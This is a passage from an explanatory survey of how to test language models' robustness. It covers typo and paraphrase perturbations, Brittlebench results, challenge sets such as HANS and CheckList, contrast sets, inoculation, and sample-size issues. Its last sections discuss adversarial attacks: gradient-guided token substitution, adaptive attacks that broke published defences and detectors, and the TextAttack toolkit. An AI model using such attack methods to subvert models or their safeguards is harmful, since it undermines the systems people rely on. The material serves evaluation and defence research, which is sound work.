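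However, breaking up words isn't always harmful. Zhu and colleagues also imitated the mistakes of text-scanning software, which confuses similar-looking characters. These errors broke words up even more than swapped letters did, but Llama 3.3 70B solved 91% of the maths problems, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters. The researchers conclude that fragments do damage when they are unfamiliar. The comparison used only 100 items, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

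A model's design also affects how well it handles perturbations. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model that builds words from characters instead of using a fixed list of tokens. When prompts were put into capitals, it lost a third as much accuracy as a comparable model with an ordinary tokenizer. An even cleaner test splits the same text into different tokens, so spelling can't be the cause if the answer changes. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares this with adding typos.

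Among the maths problems that the models had solved in their clean form, Zhu and colleagues found that swapping characters caused an error in 77% of cases when the swap fell in a number and 33% otherwise. They explain that a number often appears only once and can't be guessed from the rest of the text. But swapping the digits of 14 gives 41, which changes the problem and its answer. Some of these "errors" may be correct solutions to the altered problem, so a typo script should not change numbers.

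Other edits can reveal memorised wording. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes the characters' names in 341 maths problems and the format of the numbers in 336, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". A model that solves the original but not the version with new names may have learned that problem, or many like it, too literally. This is plausible because GSM8K has been public since 2021. But a new name also changes the tokens, which could cause the failure instead, and an evaluator can't tell which explanation is right from one failure. If the evaluator makes the same changes to newly written problems and the failures continue, the model can't simply have memorised the originals.

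Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the lists for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token $y$, then for small differences, approximately,

$$\bigl|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\bigr|\;\le\;\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert.$$

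The first factor on the right measures how strongly the answer responds to small internal changes, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from near 0 at the first layer to about 70 at the last, although one might expect a model to bring equivalent prompts closer together as it processes them. A large upper limit doesn't prove that the answers differ much, but when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive. They tested small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

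### How Brittlebench works

The broadest recent evidence comes from Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues at Meta released in March 2026 and revised in October. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families with four groups of edits:

- Word-level edits add typos, remove small words such as "the", insert spaces, or split and join words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
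- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases change the vocabulary, the grammar or both. GPT-4o wrote them.

The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. They range from school science to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. The typo setting is severe because each word has a 50% chance of being corrupted, but the script doesn't change equations.

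Romanou and colleagues checked that the edits were harmless by asking whether each edited question still contained everything needed to reach the original answer. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions with the four riskiest edits and rejected five, which gives the reported 99.8% success rate. Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and edit, and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most disagreements were probably over questions that it accepted and the experts rejected. If so, the true share of damaged questions could be around 5%, which is large next to some of the drops below.

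The check didn't cover one of the two extra benchmarks, HumanEval, in which models write short programs. Word-level edits cut Qwen 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied stray spaces from the prompt into its code, and a program with a space in the middle of a name doesn't run. Copying the spaces is a real weakness, but the low score is little evidence of whether the model could solve the problems. The retokenization study avoids this effect by putting typos only in the written description of the task.

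### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
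| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets half the questions right in every version, so no edit causes a drop. But only A and D have stable results. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right, and $\bar p$ is the average of these shares, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

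Here $\bar p=0.5$, so the total is 0.25. The difficulty part is $(0.25+0+0+0.25)/4=0.125$, and the prompt part is $(0+0.25+0.25+0)/4=0.125$. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, which is 50% here. For a model tested on several benchmarks, the researchers add up the prompt parts and the totals separately before dividing.

Most of the open models had brittleness scores of about 50%, and the two commercial models had scores of more than 25%. The score is the prompt part of the variance divided by the total variance, not the share of accuracy a model loses when prompts are edited. For example, a model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right half the time has an average accuracy of 99%. Its total variance is 0.0099 and the prompt part is 0.005, so its brittleness score is 51%.

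The score has other limits. A model that is guessing will often change its answer when anything in the prompt changes, so some of the "prompt sensitivity" on a hard benchmark like GPQA may come from not knowing the answer. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so any variation in a model's answers to the same prompt also counts towards the prompt part. They therefore call the figure an upper limit. Harsher edits would also raise the score, so scores are comparable only between models tested with the same edits.

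### How large the drops are

For each group, Romanou and colleagues report the drop under the most harmful edit, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Group of edits | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.49 points (extra spaces) | 9.32 points (typos) |
| Padding | 1.87 (quotation marks) | 0.77 (quotation marks) |
| Augmentation | 1.56 (explanatory rewording) | 4.75 (explanatory rewording) |
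| Paraphrase | 0.38 (grammar) | 5.66 (grammar) |

An average over all six word-level edits would be about half as large, at 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Choosing the worst edit also biases the comparison against the word-level group, because it has six edits to choose from and the other groups have three.

GPT-5's drop on paraphrased prompts is hard to interpret. The model lost 4.6 points on free paraphrases, but also 4.0 when the prompt gained a persona and 3.7 when only the spaces around punctuation changed. Because such different edits lowered the score by nearly the same amount, rewording may not be the cause. The drop also varies a lot between benchmarks, and repeatedly resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 might have done better with more thinking time.

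Small drops on paraphrases aren't clear proof of robustness either. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Llama 3.1 70B gained about 2 points on all three kinds of paraphrase.

The largest drop in the main results was 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 43.5% on clean questions and 21.9% on questions with quotation marks at both ends. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but a model may treat quotation marks as a sign that the text is something to quote or continue rather than a question to answer. Such drops could reflect the model's ability or the way the evaluator scores its replies.

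A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including swaps between neighbours with similar scores. The average correlation between the old and new rankings (1 means the same order) was still 0.91 for edits to spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 for edits to line breaks. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores should therefore test both on the kind of text their users write.

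### Results on newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since Brittlebench selected its models. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks with keyboard typos in 10% of the words. The typos lowered its score by 9.3 points when it answered directly and by 14.7 when it reasoned first. But in Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's drop, from 2.8 points to 2.4. The GPT-5.4 tests used a much smaller sample than the tests on open models, so part of the gap between its two modes could be due to chance.

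Other studies from 2026 report smaller and larger losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French texts. Even at the higher intensity, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points overall and by 0.9 to 4.0 with keyboard typos. The models' probabilities also became less reliable, which matters if a company uses them to decide which cases to send to a person. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the stronger models handle harmless surface edits to maths problems well. But in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random edits reduced accuracy by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and by 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

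These figures can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and the severity of the edits differ, but typos stand out in several of the studies. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 open models work out what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 with reasonable clean accuracy, typos did the most damage, while lowercase text and missing punctuation made almost no difference. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B, lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B did.

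### What the checks leave out

A perturbation check does not test whether the answer changes when it should. Suppose a sentiment model ignores the word "not". It can label both "The food was not good" and "The food was not goood" as positive, and so pass the typo check with two wrong answers. The invariance tests in the suite of Ribeiro and colleagues have the same limit.

Kodavali and Singh went beyond harmless edits to test for this fault. In some multiple-choice questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the right answer. On most benchmarks, this reduced performance more than any of their other changes. A model that picks the most plausible of the remaining options will fail these questions even if it handles typos well.

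The checks also don't search for the edits that do the most harm. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a search makes. They chose positions in a text at random and used the model's gradients to find a damaging replacement token for each. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions. The tokens found with gradients disrupted all six models more than the random ones did. The models were small, and the replacements could change the meaning, so the experiment shows the effect of searching but not how often edits that preserve the meaning cause errors.

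Random edits easily miss rare weaknesses. If a share $f$ of the allowed edits makes the model fail on an item, and a check samples $k$ edits independently, the chance that none of them causes a failure is $(1-f)^k$. With one harmful edit in a thousand, a check that samples five edits misses the weakness 99.5% of the time, and one that samples a hundred misses it about 90% of the time.

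## The case for starting with challenge sets

The edits in a perturbation check cannot expose every weakness. No typo or synonym turns "The doctors visited the lawyer" into "The lawyer visited the doctors", so a model that ignores word order can pass any number of typo and synonym checks. To find this weakness, someone has to suspect it and write sentences that expose it.

That is the main argument for testing suspected weaknesses first. However, the papers that introduced the best-known sets mostly present them as a supplement to ordinary test sets and don't compare orders of testing. The case therefore rests on results from the sets. The scores below come from models from 2016 to 2020, and newer models do much better on several of the sets.

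### From test suites to challenge sets

Challenge sets were once called test suites, and machine translation researchers used them long before neural networks became the dominant method in the field. King and Falkedal (1990), in *Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, suggested one list of sentences to cover the source language and another to cover constructions that differ between the source and target languages.

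A European project built much larger test suites between 1993 and 1996. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes about 5,000 short items for each of three languages (English, French and German), over 60% of them deliberately ungrammatical. For example, the correct "L'ingénieur vient" ("The engineer comes") is paired with "L'ingénieur viens", which has the wrong verb ending. A grammar checker should accept the first and reject the second.

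The project also had its own version of testing from easy to hard. For each point of grammar, Lehmann and colleagues recorded which other points it presupposes. Sentences that test which objects a verb can take presuppose agreement between subject and verb, so a program that can't handle agreement may fail them for that reason alone. These dependencies are a better reason for a fixed order than saving queries, but they apply within a challenge set, not between the three kinds of test.

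The FraCaS project did something similar for inference. *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* contains 346 problems from a January 1996 report. One problem is whether Mickey is a large animal, given that all mice are small animals and Mickey is a large mouse. The answer is no, so a program that carries "large" over from the premise will get it wrong.

Test suites then fell out of use for about two decades, according to *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018). Most benchmarks instead sampled naturally occurring text, where difficult constructions are rare.

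Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) returned to the older method in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. They wrote 108 English sentences whose closest French translation has a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped. They used almost only words that occurred at least 100 times in their training data, so rare vocabulary can't explain the errors. Three French speakers answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject.

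The results differed from the usual BLEU scores:

| System | BLEU | Challenge sentences handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based, less data | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based, more data | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% |
| Google's neural system | not tested | 68% |

More data raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but barely helped it with difficult constructions. Switching to a neural system added only 0.4 points of BLEU but 21 percentage points on the challenge set. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have missed most of the improvement. The set also gave developers specific faults to work on. For example, every system the researchers analysed in detail, including Google's, got all three "misses" sentences wrong.

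This method takes expert labour, and the sentences don't carry over to other tasks. Even switching from English-to-French to French-to-English translation required a new collection, *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018). An English-to-French system has to choose between "savoir" and "connaître" for "know", a choice that doesn't arise when translating from French to English.

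### Stress tests based on a model's errors

Isabelle and colleagues started from what linguists know about two languages, but researchers can also start from a model's mistakes. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues took samples of 100 errors by the best model of its type on MNLI and sorted them by likely cause. In 29% of cases, the model seemed to rely on how many words the two sentences shared. In 13%, words like "no" and "not" seemed to push it towards "contradiction". Smaller groups involved antonyms, numbers, long premises and faulty grammar.

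They then wrote programs to generate thousands of items for six of these suspected causes. Three of the tests add a statement that is always true, such as "and true is true". If $p$ is the premise, then "$p$ and something true" holds in exactly the same situations as $p$, so the correct answer stays the same. The results for the model whose errors they had read were:

| Test | Example | Accuracy |
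|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI items | | 74.2% |
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 15.1% |
| Numbers | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" | 21.2% |
| Word overlap | the hypothesis ends with "and true is true" | 47.2% |
| Negation | the hypothesis ends with "and false is not true" | 39.5% |
| Length | the premise ends with "and true is true", five times | 48.2% |
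| Spelling | "the" becomes "teh" | 51.1% |

Guessing would give about 33%. The spelling test is an ordinary perturbation check. The tests with added statements are also automatic and leave the answer unchanged, but Naik and colleagues chose the added words to trigger a suspected shortcut.

The score on antonyms is so far below chance that the model must have been following a misleading cue. Across all the models tested, about 86% of the errors on antonyms were answers of "entailment". This fits the suspicion about word overlap, since "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" differ by one word. Bad labels can't explain the result, because at least two of three annotators agreed that the correct answer was "contradiction" for 86% of a sample.

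The negation test shows that a low score doesn't prove a model has the weakness the test was meant to find. If "not" pushed the models towards "contradiction", they should have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often. Instead, they wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added words made the two sentences less alike. Anyone who reads only the accuracy of 39.5% would conclude that the model has a problem with negation. An evaluator therefore needs to look at which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

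### HANS and its three shortcuts

The challenge set HANS makes this easier because its items come in two opposite halves. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI follow one or more of three rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
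- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three are wrong, but a model can learn them from MNLI because most of the relevant training examples support them. The subsequence rule has 1,274 supporting examples and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58. The counterexamples may not prevent this. Of the 261 that contradict the lexical overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so the model could learn to treat negation as an exception and otherwise keep the rule.

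For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 different combinations of words, producing 30,000 pairs. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it described something absurd, such as a book reading a student.

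BERT's accuracy on the two halves was:

| Rule | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

A model that was merely confused by the sentences would score near 50% on both halves of HANS. BERT scored almost perfectly on one half and far below chance on the other, as it would if it usually followed the rules. People's errors were split more evenly between the halves. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with 75% on one half and 77% on the other. Three linguists averaged 97%.

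The detailed results also show that BERT didn't always follow the rules. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that only swapped subject and object. A developer can use these results to decide which training examples to add.

### CheckList

HANS tests three related suspicions about one task. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method for finding suspicions about any task. In CheckList, the evaluator fills in a table whose rows are abilities that a model needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test, shown here with results for Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019:

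- **A minimum functionality test** uses simple items with known answers. A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces sentences like "I didn't love the food." Google's service failed 76.4% of these.
- **An invariance test** makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. When the researchers replaced one place name with another in tweets to airlines, the service's answer changed in 20.8% of cases.
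- **A directional test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should never make a tweet more positive. The service's score became clearly more positive in 34.6% of cases.

The invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare the model's answers before and after a change to the input. Invariance tests are a form of perturbation check, while directional and minimum functionality tests can also detect over-stability. One minimum functionality test used a dataset in which models decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT had 91.1% accuracy on the ordinary test but failed 98.0% of pairs like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?"

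Evaluators can't always find such weaknesses by looking more closely at the ordinary test set. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the film-review sentences in SST-2 that contain a negation, but it failed 74.0% of simple test sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." In real reviews, other words often reveal the reviewer's opinion, so a model can get the answer right without handling the negation.

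Some of the failures are less damning. BERT failed on 98.4% of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where the correct label is "neutral", but its training data contained only positive and negative examples.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied how people use the method, spending about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team already had its own tests for weaknesses such as negation, and had repeatedly fixed errors that customers reported. The team still thought of about 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

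In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience in language technology had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. A third of them received no guidance, a third received a list of abilities to test, and a third received the list and the template software. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
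| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for most of the gain in bugs found. Templates multiplied the number of items by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. With six people in each group, this only suggests that a good list of suspicions matters more than a large number of items. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals.

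### Contrast sets and consistency

Templates produce many similar sentences, which may not resemble the texts a model will process in use. Contrast sets avoid this because they are slight edits of real test items. Gardner and colleagues had experts, often the original dataset's creators, write the edits. One edit changed a film review so that the writer, who "was extremely tolerant" and felt sick by the end, instead "was extremely amused" and felt happy.

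Such edits are hard to automate. A program can swap in a synonym without understanding the text, but to change the correct answer reliably and know the new one, it would usually need to be able to do the task already. The experts took one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items. To keep the set from reflecting one model's peculiarities, they worked without seeing a model's answers, unlike people who write items to fool a live model.

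The main measure is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every item right. If $C_i$ is the group made up of original item $i$ and its edited versions, and $c(x)$ is 1 when the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ groups

$$K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{x\in C_i}c(x).$$

This has the same form as worst-case accuracy, but the minimum is over a few edits written by people, most of which change the correct answer.

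One of the groups tests whether a model can put events in order. Suppose a model ignores words like "once" and "before" and always answers that Colonel Collins was picked first:

| Version (shortened) | What happened first? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked | She was picked | Right |
| Once Collins was picked, she followed a normal progression | She was picked | Right |
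| Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked | She followed a normal progression | Wrong |

The model gets two of the three right, for an accuracy of 67%, but the group counts as a failure. If every group were like this one, consistency would be zero. The difference can be greater in larger groups, since a model that makes one error in every group of five has 80% accuracy and zero consistency.

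Accuracy still limits how low or high consistency can be. Suppose each of the $N$ groups has $m$ items and the model's accuracy over all of them is $a$. It then makes $(1-a)Nm$ errors. Each error can spoil at most one group, and each spoiled group contains at most $m$ errors, so

$$1-m(1-a)\;\le\;K\;\le\;a.$$

The lower limit applies when the errors are spread over as many groups as possible, and the upper limit when they are concentrated in as few as possible. Three of the original results were:

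| Dataset and model | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (BERT) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Order of events (CogCompTime 2.0) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions (RoBERTa) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The film reviews come in pairs, so $m=2$. BERT's average accuracy over both versions was 89.0%, so its consistency could not be lower than 78.0%, which is almost exactly the reported value. BERT therefore hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. In about 22% of the pairs it got one right and one wrong, and since the correct answers are opposite, it must have given both versions the same answer. This is over-stability, and readers could not tell how common it was from either accuracy figure.

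The edited items might simply be harder. To check, the researchers answered some of them, and nobody answered items they had written. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited ones. On a reading task called Quoref, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so part of the model's 15-point drop there may come from harder or less clear items.

### Missing training data or a limit of the model?

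A low score on a challenge set doesn't show why the model fails. The model may be unable to learn the skill, or its training data may have contained too few relevant examples. In the second case, a little extra data might solve the problem, and the low score would reflect a gap in the training data more than a weakness in the model.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. They train a model on the original data, train it further on a small number of challenge items, and then test it on fresh items from both sources. The name comes from vaccination, in which a patient receives a small dose of a pathogen. They distinguish three outcomes:

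| After the extra training | Interpretation | Challenge sets with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling, length |
| The score on the original test falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Numbers, misleading sentences in reading comprehension |

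Liu and colleagues ran most of these experiments with the stress tests from Naik and colleagues and two models that predate BERT. Training one of the models on just 100 challenge items, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation. Extra training hardly helped with spelling errors, even when that model had access to individual letters.

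The numbers test shows why a drop on the original items matters. One model closed the gap after training on 100 examples, though it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on cues such as "more than" and "less than", are enough to get over 80% of the items right. The model had probably learned similar cues, which then misled it on ordinary sentences. In the reading task, the misleading sentence always came at the end of the passage, so the model could learn to ignore the last sentence.

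Even the first outcome can overstate what a model has learned. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to a copy of every training example and retrained two models. One then scored 68.9% on new items with the same phrase, but 49.0% when the phrase was "green is not red". The model had learned to handle one phrase but still couldn't ignore irrelevant statements in general. Developers should therefore test an inoculated model on a different version of the challenge.

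McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to BERT's training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. They then left some sentence types out of training and tested BERT on those. It correctly classified 96% of pairs like "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" and "The lawyers advised the manager". But it got none of the passive sentences right when the premise entailed the hypothesis, probably because all the passive examples left in its training data had the opposite answer. On another team's sentences comparing two things, where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but it didn't apply it consistently to new kinds of sentences.

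Inoculation has had mixed results on other tasks. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a model that reasons about tables improved on the challenge items after training on 100 to 300 examples but got worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) warns that a model may learn the quirks of the challenge set. The method is uninformative when nearly all the items have the same answer, as in the antonym test, because the model can learn to give that answer every time.

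How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who says that a type of model can't understand negation has to rule out missing training data as the cause of the failure. For a company about to release a model, the failure is real whatever caused it, and missing data is a better cause to find because it is easier to fix. This also supports running challenge sets early, while the developer can still change the training data.

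### Small samples and unstable scores

Handwritten sets are often small. Isabelle and colleagues had only three sentences for many of their constructions. A system that handles a construction correctly 70% of the time has a 34% chance of getting all three sentences right ($0.7^3$), so a perfect score on three sentences is weak evidence that it handles the construction reliably.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread in language research. Suppose two models would get 70% and 80% of all possible items right. If their results are independent, a set of 108 items would show a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take about 290 items. Testing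 both models on the same items can reduce that number, because some of the chance variation cancels out.

Templates can produce thousands of items, but near-copies add little information. A model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. If the average correlation between results on two items from a template is $\rho$, then $n$ items are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

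independent ones for judging how well models trained in the same way handle that construction. With 1,000 items and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number is about 10.

Challenge-set scores can vary widely between training runs of the same model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The original HANS study reported 0% for the one BERT model it tested, but another training run might have produced a much higher score.

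*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) argues that such swings occur because the models haven't learned the difficult skill reliably and the similarity of the items magnifies every change. It recommends training a model several times, reporting how much the scores vary and writing more diverse items.

At least some of the variation reflects a real difference between models that looked identical on the ordinary test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that the 100 models fall into two groups on the word-overlap part of HANS. One group used grammar and did relatively well, while the other treated sentences roughly as unordered collections of words and failed badly. Researchers who compared the models' parameters found essentially the same two groups. A company that plans to release one particular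 model should therefore run the challenge set on that model, since the published score of another copy may not apply.

### Weaknesses that nobody suspects

The tests also depend on what their writers think of. In the CheckList study, participants without guidance mostly tested typos and vocabulary and never reached negation or the order of events. A better list of what to test helps, but it can include only weaknesses that someone has already imagined. Naik and colleagues examined a model's actual errors and found no obvious cause for 26% of them, so nobody could have written a stress test for those errors.

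## The case for starting with adversarial attacks

A program can search for a model's errors without a theory of what causes them, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. The case for running such a search first is strongest when someone profits from the errors. A spammer whose message is blocked by a filter will reword it and try again. Only one wording has to work, so how the filter handles typical typos doesn't matter to the spammer.

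*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) extends the argument to systems that nobody is attacking. A million random tests would probably miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion, but a search might find it. If a capable attacker can't cause an error, chance events within the same limits are unlikely to cause one either.

On this view, a test that needs few queries adds little when the question is whether to accept a model. A bad result is enough to reject the model, but an attack can do that too, and a good result isn't enough to accept it. The saving in queries can also be small. On SNLI, Jin and colleagues needed an average of only 60 queries per sentence pair to attack BERT with TextFooler. Suppose a typo check makes five edits per pair and the attack would reject every model. By the earlier formula, the check should come first only if it rejects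 more than about 8% of models (5/60).

### Testing the attack as well as the model

When an attack finds no errors, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to begin with a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can say what would count as breaking the model. For a spam filter, the threat model might say that the attacker wants to get spam accepted, can reword the message but has to keep the sales pitch, and may learn only whether each version got through.

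The evaluator should also assume that the attacker knows how any defence works, and adapt the attack to it. Carlini and colleagues consider a test "of very limited utility" if it uses only existing, unadapted attacks. Those attacks were tuned on older models, and a new defence may happen to disable them. For example, some defences hide the gradients that an attack follows but leave the model's errors in place.

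A few checks can reveal a broken attack. Its success rate should rise as the permitted changes get larger, until the model does no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking for the hardness inversion described earlier by trying at least 10,000 random changes per item. These should succeed less often than the attack. Random edits are therefore still useful when attacks come first.

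Evaluators should also combine the results of several attacks item by item. Let $c_i(a)$ be 1 if the model still answers item $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For a collection of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}c_i(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(a).$$

Suppose one attack breaks the first half of the items and another breaks the second half. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, the figure on the right. An attacker who can use both breaks every item, so the figure on the left is zero.

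Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test for weak attacks. They plant an error in a model and see whether the attack finds it. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image. Some are well within the permitted amount of change, and others are exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, so that most of the defence stays in place.
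3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the original and the mildly altered copies, and a different answer for the copies at the limit. It must separate the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new model, starting from the unaltered image. Some permitted change is certain to flip the answer, so an attack that finds none is too weak.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the attacks used in the original evaluations of 13 published defences for image classifiers. An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of the images, and the attacks in 11 of the evaluations failed.

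One of these attacks found the planted error in only 4% of images, because a programming mistake let the model's behaviour change during the attack. The researchers fixed the mistake and gave the attack 75 steps instead of 20. It then found every planted error, and the defended model's accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence included a detector for suspicious images, but its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. A new attack on both the model and the detector cut the defence's score from the published 99% to below 12%.

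Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences (nine whose evaluations failed the test and the two whose evaluations passed), so the sample wasn't random and the result doesn't show that 11 in 13 evaluations are unsound in general. The test can also be wrong. It passed two flawed evaluations, and four later attacks failed it even though they were strong enough to break the defences.

All this evidence comes from images. An attacker can change every pixel slightly and use gradients to choose the direction, whereas a text attack has to replace whole letters or words. Many language models also have no special defence that could disable an attack. The reasoning still applies to text, because how informative a failed search is depends on how thorough it was.

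### A text attack as a search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a toolkit that builds 16 published attacks from four interchangeable parts:

- **The goal** defines success. It is usually any wrong answer, but an attack on a translation system might aim to change every word of the translation.
- **The transformation** produces candidate edits, such as synonyms or typos.
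- **The constraints** rule out candidates that change the text too much.
- **The search method** decides which candidates to try on the model, and in what order.

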